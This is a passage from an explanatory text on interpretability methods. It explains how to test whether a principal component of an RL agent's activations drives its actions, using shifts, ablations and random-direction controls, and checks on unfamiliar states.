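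The same approach works for a principal component. The researcher first writes down which action should change, and in which states, if the component is shifted or removed. To shift it, the researcher adds δa to the activation vector, where a is the component's direction and δ is the size of the shift. To remove it, the researcher subtracts its score times a, which sets the activation along that direction to its average in every state.

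On the top-middle square, the logit for "right" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "up". A shift of δ along the second component reduces this lead by √2 × δ, so the agent should switch to "up" once δ passes 1.06. At that point the square's score is still within the range of the five recorded squares. A shift of any size along the first component changes both logits equally, so it should not affect the agent's choice. Removing the second component should change the action on both "up" squares to "right". Removing the first should change no actions, even though it accounts for 90% of the variance.

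In the last hidden layer these predictions are simple arithmetic, because

W(h + δa) + b = Wh + (b + δWa)

A fixed shift therefore has the same effect as changing the readout's biases, raising the logits of some actions by the same amount in every state. This could make an agent drift left without giving it a new goal. An agent whose goal had changed to a coin in the middle of a level would move toward the coin from either side. Testing for a change of goal requires intervening in an earlier layer, as in Heist, and starting the agent from different sides of the new target.

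The next step is to compare the effect of a shift along the component with the effects of equally long shifts along random directions. A direction with nothing special about it would have a larger effect than all of 99 random directions only 1% of the time. In a large layer this test is too easy to pass, because most random directions have little effect on any particular output. In a layer of 512 units, a random shift typically changes the gap between two logits by only about 4% as much as the most effective shift of the same length. The difference between two randomly chosen activation vectors, rescaled to that length, is a stricter control because it follows the layer's natural variation. If the component is removed instead of shifted, the control should remove a similar amount of variance.

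The shifted activations should also stay close to ones the network produces on its own. For instance, ReLU units never output negative numbers, so a shift that makes an activation negative gives the rest of the network an input it has never received.

Finally, the researcher repeats the test on unfamiliar states. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows why, using a language model that operates web pages and sometimes picks page elements that don't exist. Steering the model along a probe's direction cut these errors by up to 85%, but the steering became much less effective when the researchers changed the text format of the list of available actions. The direction had apparently captured the format along with the error.

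The component affects the agent's choices in the way the researcher thought if the action changes as predicted, the controls have much less effect, and the result holds on new states. It may still be only one of several routes to the same behaviour, as with the buzzsaws. If changing random directions does as much harm as changing the component, the intervention has probably just disrupted the network. An effect that appears only at extreme values shows that the component can control the action, but not that it normally does.

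A negative result is conclusive only in the last hidden layer. If a shift there changes all the logits equally, the component has no influence on that choice of action. In an earlier layer, the shift may have been too small, other units may have compensated, or the change may have faded before reaching the output, as seems to have happened in π0.5. Checking whether the shift is still measurable in the next few layers could rule out fading.
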